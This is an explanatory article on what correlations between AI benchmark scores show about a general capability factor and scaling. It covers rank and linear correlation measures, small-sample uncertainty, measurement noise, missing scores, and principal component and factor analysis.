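# What correlations between AI benchmarks show about how capabilities scale

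## What benchmark correlations are used to infer

AI benchmark correlations are statistical relationships between AI models' scores on different benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The correlations are mostly positive, so a model that leads in mathematics usually also does well in coding and science. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, interprets this pattern as evidence of "a common factor driving AI capabilities". Some forecasters go further and argue that if one general capability is growing, abilities that nobody has tested yet, such as working alone on a project for weeks, will improve too.

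The evidence comes from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Any two columns have a correlation, which ranges from -1 to 1 and is high when the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other. The median correlation in Epoch AI's collection is 0.73. These tables are missing many scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but only 42% of its cells are filled, because the oldest benchmarks have few results for recent models and the newest have few for early ones.

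Researchers sort benchmarks by what the tasks require. Reasoning benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and FrontierMath (mathematics up to research level), ask questions that take several steps of inference. Multimodal benchmarks add images, video or other non-text input. In agentic benchmarks, the model uses tools in an environment over many steps to finish a task, such as fixing a real bug in a software project in SWE-bench. *PACE* (2026), which looks for cheap stand-ins for agentic tests, says that older single-answer benchmarks don't test acting over longer stretches, using tools, or recovering from mistakes.

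Capability labels overlap. SWE-bench Multimodal, for example, involves the same kind of software repair as SWE-bench but adds screenshots and diagrams, so it fits two labels. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 single-turn benchmarks. It found that model rankings on benchmarks with different capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks with the same label.

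### Scores and capabilities

A score is the number a model gets on a benchmark under particular test conditions. A capability is what the score is meant to measure, such as the ability to do mathematics wherever it is needed. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care little about any particular mathematics benchmark but do care whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a measurement matches what it is meant to measure.

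A model's benchmark score can change even when its capability doesn't. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released with a claimed score of 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times, got an average of 55%, and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a broader Epoch analysis in which prompt wording, the testing tool and the randomness setting all affected results, and the company serving the model affected them most. Benchmark questions can also contain errors. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest, so Epoch AI rescales those scores before using them.

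A benchmark sometimes measures a different capability from the one it is meant to measure. BBQ, for example, is a test of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the correct answer is "not answerable". A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with those on reasoning benchmarks than with those on the other bias benchmarks. This is more likely to be because BBQ is partly a reasoning test than because fairness and reasoning are linked.

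Units are also a problem. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't solve this, because the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions. Claims that capability has doubled or is speeding up therefore depend on those assumptions too.

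### The argument in four steps

The inference from correlations to forecasts runs as follows:

1. Across models, scores on benchmark A and benchmark B correlate.
2. So A and B have a cause in common, some general capability.
3. That cause grows with compute, or with time.
4. So scores on B will grow, and so will ability C, which nobody has tested.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on three agentic benchmarks in two steps. They predicted a model's rating on Chatbot Arena (a site where people vote between two models' answers) from its release date, and then predicted its agentic score from the rating. One reason they used the rating was that they thought it "conceptually plausible" that an underlying general capability predicts the rest. *PACE* argues that SWE-bench scores should in principle be predictable from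 cheaper benchmarks, because those benchmarks measure the skills SWE-bench requires, namely planning, code generation and verification.

Epoch AI maintains an index based on this idea, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated jointly from many benchmarks. It then fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value back into an expected score on that benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, notes that tracking a long trend requires combining benchmarks, because each one gives only a narrow picture and quickly stops distinguishing the best models as they reach its ceiling. Developers also use such indices, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview refers to an internal version of ECI.

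Each step needs an assumption of its own, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

The correlation between two benchmarks, A and B, depends on the models tested as well as on the benchmarks, so a forecaster has to assume that it also holds among the models of interest. Epoch AI's data for one agentic measure run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart in capability will rank the same way on almost any test. Next year's leading models will be much closer to one another. If A and B agree only across the wide range, their correlation is a poor guide to which of next year's models will be good at B.

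The inference that goes furthest beyond the data is that correlated benchmarks share a common cause. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two opposite statistical models. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and the benchmarks are uncorrelated. In the other, a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks share, and the rest is noise or specific to individual questions. Positive correlations rule out complete independence, but they don't establish a single ability, because several partly related abilities would also produce them.

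Even if one statistical dimension dominates benchmark scores, its cause remains open. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would, to a first approximation, produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want a model that can handle everything. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, while early language models learned to predict the next word of web text and then beat specialised systems at a range of language tasks.

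The claim about growth depends on the input continuing to rise and the common cause continuing to respond to it. Even a real general ability could stall if money, data or chips ran short. The measurement might also be misleading. The essay on y-axes argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their day, and that the apparent acceleration in 2024 in both ECI and the length of tasks models can complete may therefore be an artefact that the two measures share.

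The prediction that B will keep rising is better supported than the prediction that C will rise too. Even in the contingent world, scores on B could keep rising for as long as developers pay for the work, and Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue on that condition. No benchmark in the score matrix measures C, and perhaps no developer has trained for it. In the deep world, C should still rise with the rest. Otherwise, the correlation between A and B gives little reason to expect C to improve, because C might depend on something neither benchmark requires, such as noticing and undoing one's own errors over several weeks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a capability scale to compare AI prices, says of its own data that the generalisation inference "is not established" and that capability may have one dimension or several.

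Two Anthropic models illustrate how much a general index can leave out. The trade magazine R&D World reports that Claude Mythos Preview scores 158.3 on Anthropic's internal index and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 155.5. Mythos Preview leads by 77.8% to 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs in large codebases, and by 59.0% to 38.4% on SWE-bench Multimodal. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic computed the Opus 4.8 index figure from a small subset (n=11), and because index points and percentage points are different units. A benchmark with a steep curve can also turn a small lead on the index into a large lead in score, even if no second ability is involved. But researchers need benchmark results to fit that curve, so they can't fit one for an ability that hasn't been tested.

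### Scaling with respect to what

The claim that capabilities grow with compute or time can mean several things. Scaling is the regular change of performance with some input, so a statement about scaling is incomplete unless it names the input. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Model size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Inference compute is the calculation a trained model uses to produce an answer. Calendar time, in practice, means the model's release date.

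The best-known results are the neural scaling laws. As Kearns summarises them, a language model's errors at predicting text fall smoothly along a power law when developers increase parameters, training data and compute in the right proportions. The laws cover only prediction of text like the training text. Whether mathematics scores improve as smoothly and whether agents get better at finishing a week's work are separate empirical questions.

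Unlike the other inputs, release date does not itself affect a model's performance. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a rough aggregate of better algorithms and more training compute. It still tracks performance very well. *The Price of Intelligence* finds a rank correlation of 0.880 between release date and its capability measure across 757 models. For model size, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites earlier work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models, in which a general factor correlated with parameter count at about 0.6. The two correlations come from different models and measures, so the difference between them means little, but neither input can simply substitute for the other.

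The accuracy of a forecast also depends on whether it uses release date or training compute as its input. Pimpale and colleagues tested their methods on 38 models by hiding the later ones and predicting their scores. Release date gave smaller errors than training compute when the methods first predicted an intermediate capability measure and then used it to predict scores. Training compute did slightly better when they predicted scores directly. The compute figures covered only pre-training, the long initial run on text, and left out later training and inference. Pimpale and colleagues warned that leaving out inference compute might make their forecasts too low.

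Suppose scores rose over two years mainly because developers let models work longer on each answer. The trend over calendar time would be real, but a forecaster who mistook it for a law about training compute would expect larger training runs alone to continue it, which might not happen.

### The origin in human testing

The reasoning dates back to Spearman (1904), *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, which compared the rankings of 22 boys at an English preparatory school in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, a pattern now known as a positive manifold. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, mathematics and tone discrimination at 0.45, and music and tone discrimination, the lowest pair, at 0.40. Spearman had first adjusted the school rankings for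 age, which correlated with class order at 0.76. From these and other results he concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", which he provisionally named general intelligence. He also wrote that this conclusion needed far more evidence before anyone could accept it even as a general principle, and he declined to speculate about what the function was. Psychologists still disagree about what it is. As Krakauer explains, one can accept the general factor as a statistical regularity and deny that any single mental capacity produces it.

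Spearman's method is easy to apply to AI models, but they are very different from his human subjects. Human testers draw people from a population that nobody designed for the test, whereas developers build each model to improve on the one before. Later models are therefore better than early ones at everything, which Krakauer notes inflates correlations between eras. Krakauer's 39 models also come from only six developers, whose training texts overlap. Kearns adds that human populations have no scaling laws, and finds that when researchers apply the statistical models of human testing to AI, the "capability" they extract tends to be a proxy for the number of parameters.

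Developers can also see many of the tests in advance and optimise for them. Spearman met a mild form of this problem in results from Columbia University, where correlations between academic subjects were smaller than his and only partly fitted his pattern. He argued that university students had already chosen the studies that served their main purpose and divided their effort accordingly, which obscured the natural correlations. Finding those, in his view, required pupils who meet "in every department on relatively equal terms". AI developers who train for every popular benchmark at once could produce the opposite distortion, creating strong correlations between abilities that have little to do with one another.

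## Measuring how far two benchmarks agree

Any claim that AI capabilities rise together starts with the correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks. Researchers measure this correlation with three coefficients, which can give quite different values for the same models.

Pearson's correlation (r) uses the scores themselves. For each model, the calculation subtracts the average score on benchmark A from the model's score, does the same on benchmark B, and multiplies the two differences. It then adds up these products over all models and divides the total by the square root of the product of two sums, the sum of squared differences on A and the sum of squared differences on B. The result is 1 only if the models lie exactly on a rising straight line when their scores on one benchmark are plotted against their scores on the other.

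Scores on two benchmarks rarely fall on a straight line. Suppose five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95% on a hard test and 70, 90, 96, 98 and 99% on an easy one. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but Pearson's correlation is only 0.88 because the better models' scores on the easy test are bunched near 100%. Spearman's rank correlation (rho) applies the same calculation to the models' ranks instead of their scores, and here it is 1. Epoch AI uses ranks because it expects saturation to make the relationships between benchmarks non-linear.

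More generally, rank correlations stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, while Pearson's correlation can change (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025, *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*). They are also less sensitive to a single outlier. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) added one stray point to a sample of 200 with a Pearson correlation of 0.23. Depending on where they put it, Pearson's correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 and Spearman's from 0.20 to 0.23. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so a lead of 0.1 points can count as much as a lead of 20.

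Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.6 means the benchmarks agree on 80% of pairs and disagree on 20%. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho. For normally distributed scores with a Pearson correlation of 0.8, the conversion formulas from de Winter and colleagues give a rho of 0.79 and a tau of 0.59. Comparing a study that reports tau with one that reports rho therefore requires converting one measure to the other first.

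### A worked example with four models

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do one kind of research on other AI models. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 features inside a small Google model. Four of the ten agents also had comparable scores on the Intelligence Index, a single number that the company Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks.

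| Model | Intelligence Index | Rank | SAEScientist-Bench | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 1 | 65.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 2 | 62.93 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 3 | 57.28 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 4 | 59.57 | 3 | 1 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's formula simplifies to

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² - 1)),

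where n is the number of models. Here that is 1 - (6 × 2)/(4 × 15), or 0.8. On the same four models Kendall's tau is 0.67, since five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, and Pearson's correlation is 0.90.

Tan and colleagues call the rho of 0.8 a strong correlation, but with only four models it could arise by chance. There are 24 ways to order four models. One matches the index exactly and three others differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, so 4 of the 24 give a rho of 0.8 or more. A benchmark that ranked the models at random would therefore score at least 0.8 about 17% of the time and match the index exactly about 4% of the time.

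The single disagreement also depends on a one-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the index. If they swapped places there, rho would be 1. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in a different harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) from the other three, which might partly explain its lower rank.

The benchmark's overall score averages three components. The component for how selectively a feature responds to its concept has a rho of 1.0 with the index, and the other two have 0.4 each. Ranking the four models at random would give a rho of at least 0.4 in 9 cases out of 24. The 1.0 depends on Grok 4.6 beating GPT-5.6 Sol by 90.11 to 90.03, although each model's score varied by more than 0.8 points between runs. Four models are too few to show whether the benchmark is related to general capability.

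### How sample size limits the estimate

The usual way to put an interval around a Pearson correlation is Fisher's transformation, which *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) describes as the best-known approximation. It converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)),

which is roughly normally distributed with variance 1/(n - 3). For a 95% interval, add and subtract 1.96/√(n - 3), then convert both ends back to correlations.

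If the observed correlation is 0.8, z is 1.10. With 10 models, the margin is 1.96/√7, or 0.74, so z ranges from 0.36 to 1.84 and the correlation from 0.34 to 0.95. With 50 models, the interval for the correlation is 0.67 to 0.88. With 5 models, it is about -0.28 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anything from mildly negative to nearly perfect.

Spearman's coefficient has a slightly wider confidence interval than Pearson's when scores are roughly normal. In simulations by de Winter and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient was up to 18% larger than that of Pearson's. With strongly skewed scores, Pearson's varied more. Small samples also lower Spearman's coefficient on average. With five observations and a true correlation of 0.8, its expected value is about 0.69. Pohle and colleagues warn that the usual approximations for Spearman's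 confidence intervals are inaccurate, and they supply replacements. These rely on large-sample theory, so they offer limited help with a handful of models.

### Noise in the scores

Even with thousands of models, noisy benchmarks would correlate less than the capabilities they measure. The reliability of a benchmark is the share of its score variance that reflects stable differences between models. Spearman worked out its effect on correlations in 1904:

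observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Suppose two capabilities have a true correlation of 0.95, and their benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Measurement error will lower the observed correlation to about 0.75. Even if the benchmarks measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would average only about 0.79, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Statisticians call this effect attenuation and correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by that square root.

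Short tests are a common source of noise. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 30 questions, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points. This noise matters more when the models are similar. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is about 0.83, but if the standard deviation is 5 points, it falls to about 0.23. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) similarly found that small subsets of test questions agreed with whole benchmarks more often about which of two models was better when the models were further apart.

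Agentic benchmarks add another source of noise, because an agent may take a different route each time. Tan and colleagues ran each of their ten agents three times and published the variation. From this we can roughly estimate a reliability of about 0.89 for the three-run averages and about 0.73 for a single run. Two of the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.8, account for most of the noise. The true figures are probably lower, because rerunning the same 20 tasks doesn't measure how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks.

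The attenuation formula assumes that the errors on the two benchmarks are independent, but they often aren't. If a bad prompt template or a faulty connection lowers one model's scores on both benchmarks, the shared error raises the observed correlation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work in which scores moved by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts and by more than 5 points between harnesses. Correcting upwards for noise is therefore only safe when the two scores come from separate runs and setups.

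### Models that are near-copies

Fisher's interval assumes that the rows of the score matrix are independent, but many rows come from related models. *AI Cartography* calls this problem pseudo-replication on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, where many entries are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting them separately makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the results towards the model families with the most entries.

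Suppose every model in the four-model example appeared twice, at two effort settings (how long the model may reason before it answers) with nearly identical scores. Rho would hardly change, at 0.81. But a test that treated the eight rows as independent would put the probability of getting a correlation this high by chance below 2.5%, down from 17%, even though nobody had tested a new model. If scores differed a lot between effort settings, the correlation itself could change too, because extra reasoning can raise a model's scores on both benchmarks. The correlation would then partly reflect inference compute as well as differences between models.

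One remedy is to keep a single row per model, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do, usually choosing the setting that the developer features. They point out that otherwise one variant's scores would nearly determine another's, and the apparent structure in the table would come from repeated measurement of the same model. Keeping one row per model removes duplicate settings but leaves different models from the same family.

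A cluster bootstrap accounts for the similarity of models within a family by resampling whole families. It draws families at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original table, and includes every model in each family drawn. It then calculates the correlation and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Adding another near-copy to a family barely narrows this interval, because a family's models are always drawn or left out together.

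The method needs a reasonable number of families, though. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated Kendall correlations among 15 benchmarks from 11 models, which they sorted into four families. Four families allow only 35 different draws, too few for a trustworthy interval. Three of the four are also related, since they are Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek series made by training Qwen models on the output of a DeepSeek model. Nine of the 11 models therefore have a Qwen background. The researchers chose families whose models differed clearly in size because one of their measures required it. That was sensible for that measure, but it left little independent evidence about correlations.

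### Missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but could fill only 4,493 of the 59,408 cells (7.6%) in a table of models against benchmarks. After they merged duplicates and dropped rarely tested models and benchmarks, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Stricter thresholds left a table almost half full, but with only 53 models and 53 benchmarks.

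A correlation between two benchmarks can use only the models that have scores on both. If the 23.3% of scores that are available were scattered at random, two benchmarks would share on average fewer than five of the 84 models. In practice, the scores are concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks, so some pairs of benchmarks share many models and others share none. Developers also choose which results to publish and have little reason to publish embarrassing ones. The models that two benchmarks share may therefore be unusual in ways that affect the correlation.

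The simplest approach calculates each correlation from whichever models have both scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) describes this pairwise method and an alternative, expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing scores from the current correlations and re-estimating the correlations from the completed scores. The pairwise method is transparent, but each correlation describes a different set of models, so the correlations may be inconsistent with one another. If benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.9 and B and C also correlate at 0.9 across the same models, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more across those models, but a pairwise table can easily give 0.3 for A and C. Anyone extracting a general factor from such a table has to correct the inconsistency first.

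Expectation maximisation gives a consistent table, but it assumes that the available scores explain why the others are missing, and selective publication breaks that assumption. Neither method can estimate correlations well when too few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Smola classes an earlier version of the Zeng and Papailiopoulos table (83 models, 49 benchmarks, 33.8% filled) as "estimation-limited" for this reason.

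Another option is to fill the gaps with predictions and treat the table as complete. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a method for this called BenchPress, which describes each model by two numbers and predicts all its scores from them. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to help someone decide whether to run a test, which is the method's purpose, but the predictions would be a poor basis for measuring correlations. Because every missing score is derived from the same two numbers, the predicted scores on different benchmarks will move together, and a correlation calculated from them partly reflects the assumption that two numbers are enough. The error was also measured on scores that someone chose to publish, and unpublished scores may be harder to predict.

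### Ceilings and floors

As well as a ceiling for the best models, a benchmark has a floor, where the weakest models all score near zero and it can't separate them either.

Rank correlations handle a curved relationship between two benchmarks better than they handle a floor, where several models get the lowest possible score. Suppose ten models have ten different scores on benchmark A, while on the much harder benchmark B the weakest five all get zero and the other five keep their order from A. The tied models share an average rank, and Spearman's correlation is 0.94. Pohle and colleagues discuss how ties can keep the usual rank correlations below 1 even when the underlying agreement is perfect. In this example, we can't tell whether the agreement is perfect, because B doesn't show how the bottom five differ. A slightly easier version of B might have put them in the opposite order from A.

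Near a benchmark's maximum score, models seldom tie, but small accidents decide their order. A lead of 98.4% to 98.1% may come from one ambiguous question, yet rank correlation treats it like any other difference in order. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the logit transformation, ln(p/(1 - p)) for a score p, which stretches both ends of the scale so that a step from 95% to 98% is more than twice as large as one from 50% to 60%. This often straightens the relationship between an easy test and a hard one, which helps with Pearson's correlation, but it doesn't change rank correlation because the models stay in the same order.

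The results of Qian and colleagues may include both a ceiling effect and a floor effect. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, scores ran from 49% to 87%, and the researchers suspected a ceiling because the test separated the models weakly. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 questions, scores ran from 0% to 53%. AIME's average Kendall correlation with the other mathematics benchmarks was 0.52, while the other four benchmarks had averages between 0.70 and 0.76. AIME may require a different kind of mathematics. But a short test on which weak models score nothing would agree less with the others even if it measured the same ability, so the low correlation is weak evidence for a separate ability.

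### Epoch AI's study

The median correlation of 0.73 comes from Epoch AI's study. The researchers used their own collection of benchmark data and kept a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. They calculated Spearman's correlation for each pair and sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

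The web page's summary and its description of the method differ on two details. The summary gives 17 benchmarks, with medians of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. The description of the method gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the medians. Epoch AI's newsletter version also gives 15 benchmarks, but its medians match the summary, so the swap is almost certainly a mistake. The 17 may come from a later update of the data.

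Kendall's measure makes these figures easier to judge. If scores were normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.73 would mean that two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would be about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different ones. So two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, would agree only slightly more often than two from different categories. This small difference is hard to explain if each category measures an unrelated ability.

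It is less clear how firmly the data support this. The minimum of five shared models is very low, and a correlation of 0.8 from only five models is compatible with a very wide range of true values. The median of about a hundred pairs is much more stable than any single correlation, but the pairs reuse the same models and benchmarks, so they provide far less evidence than a hundred independent pairs would. Noise probably lowers both category medians, and it might lower one more than the other if, for example, the mathematics tests are shorter. The gap of 0.11 could be considerably smaller or larger with a different selection of models.

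Epoch AI lists small samples, selective coverage and differing ranges of release dates as limitations of its results. One of its benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks might rank some of them differently. The study also reports correlations between individual benchmarks and Epoch's own capability index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96 with a median of 0.90. High values are expected because the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs.

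## Extracting a general factor from many benchmarks

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret individually. Researchers therefore look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation the benchmarks share. They usually use principal component analysis or factor analysis, which treat noise differently. Both methods require a rule for deciding whether one dimension is enough.

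### From correlations to a first component

To run a principal component analysis, a researcher first rescales each column of the score matrix to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance of p benchmarks is p. The next step is to give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across models. Its weights v and its variance λ satisfy

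R v = λ v,

where R is the correlation matrix. Mathematicians call λ an eigenvalue of R, and λ/p is the component's share of the total variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to p components, whose eigenvalues add up to p.

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the first component is their sum, which has an eigenvalue of 1.8 and explains 90% of the variance. The second is their difference, which has an eigenvalue of 0.2 and explains the other 10%. A model scores high on the sum by doing well on both benchmarks, and high on the difference by doing better on one than on the other.

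If p benchmarks all correlate at r, they get equal weights and the first component's share is

(1 + (p - 1) × r) / p.

Real correlations vary, but putting their average into the formula gives the minimum share of variance that the first component can take. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, which gives a minimum of 75%. If 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category, the minimum would be 81%. After Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, their average correlation was 0.71. The formula then gives a minimum of 77%, which matches the share he reports.

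The formula equals r + (1 - r)/p, which is only slightly more than r. So saying that one component explains 80% of the variance adds little to saying that the benchmarks correlate at a bit under 0.8.

A first component that explains a large share of the variance doesn't rule out a second ability either. Suppose six of the 12 benchmarks test reasoning and six test agentic work, which are two distinct abilities, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.7 between the groups. The first component explains 77% of the variance and weights all 12 benchmarks equally. The second component, which contrasts reasoning with agentic work, has an eigenvalue of 0.8 and explains only 7%.

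### Common and unique variance

A principal component is a sum of whole scores, including their noise and whatever is peculiar to each benchmark. Factor analysis separates these from what the benchmarks have in common. With one factor, the model for each benchmark is

score = loading × factor + unique part.

The unique part contains noise and any ability that only this benchmark requires. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.

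If every pair of p benchmarks correlates at r, the general factor explains a share r of the total variance, while the first principal component explains r + (1 - r)/p. With 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the factor explains 73% and the component 75%. With five benchmarks correlated at 0.5, the figures are 50% and 60%, so principal component analysis of a few benchmarks makes the general dimension look stronger than factor analysis does.

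Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a widely used method called principal axis factoring. It replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of how much variance each benchmark shares with the others, based for instance on how well the other benchmarks predict its scores. The eigenvalues and weights of this reduced matrix give loadings, which are used to improve the estimates. These steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

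The researchers also ran their analysis with principal components and found that a single task dominated several of them. For 13 models with Chatbot Arena ratings, the average of a model's factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its rating, compared with 0.28 for the average of its component scores. But a plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86, so the ratings give little reason to prefer the factors to a plain average.

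With more than one factor, many sets of loadings fit the same correlations equally well, and the researcher chooses among them by "rotating" the factors. The example with reasoning and agentic benchmarks has at least three equivalent descriptions:

- a general factor that explains 75% of the variance, plus a contrast between the two groups that explains 5%;
- a reasoning factor and an agentic factor that correlate at 0.875;
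- two uncorrelated factors, with each benchmark loading at 0.77 on its own group's factor and 0.45 on the other.

A general factor can therefore disappear from the results because of a choice of rotation, without any change in the data.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. The rule can keep too many components. In a table of 60 models and 44 unrelated benchmarks, chance alone would usually push the largest eigenvalue above 3 and more than a dozen others above 1. The rule can also keep too few, as in the example above, where the contrast between reasoning and agentic work has an eigenvalue of only 0.8.

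Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those from random data. The researcher shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys the correlations, and recalculates the eigenvalues. After thousands of repetitions, a component counts as real if its eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with six benchmarks and nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis would reject it because the threshold was 1.92.

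However, parallel analysis can easily miss a second factor when the first is strong. Krakauer's main analysis uses five benchmarks and the 19 models with scores on all of them. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, so the other four summed to only 0.50. The second therefore could not have reached its threshold of 1.48.

In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. Its Tucker-Lewis index (a measure of fit) was 0.814, below their minimum of 0.95. They cite research in which parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

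### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Two more studies show how much the counts can differ. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed early language models, including several versions of GPT-3. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores that Artificial Analysis had collected for newer models.

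| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method (balances fit against simplicity) | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then changes to improve fit | A general factor (66% of variance) and a smaller group factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
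| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor (75% of variance) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | One component (90% of variance) |

The rules account for part of the difference. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to explain 85% of the variance, and Haznitrama and colleagues would have needed at least one more factor to meet that requirement. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The highest loading on the one labelled "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, for a test of spotting toxic comments. All eight factors reappeared when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, but a stable statistical pattern need not be a separate ability. The researchers do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

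The factors also depend on which benchmarks are included. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of how well a model predicts text, and these formed their own factor alongside comprehension and reasoning. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests come from one benchmark, MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are nearly the same test.

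Haznitrama and colleagues had only two clearly agentic benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) and τ-Bench (conversations in which the model also uses tools). These load on the general factor at 0.83 and 0.82, compared with 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. If the two shared only the general factor, they would correlate at 0.68. A clearly higher correlation would suggest that they also share an agentic ability. But a factor usually needs three or more benchmarks to define it, so the analysis was unlikely to find a separate agentic factor with only two.

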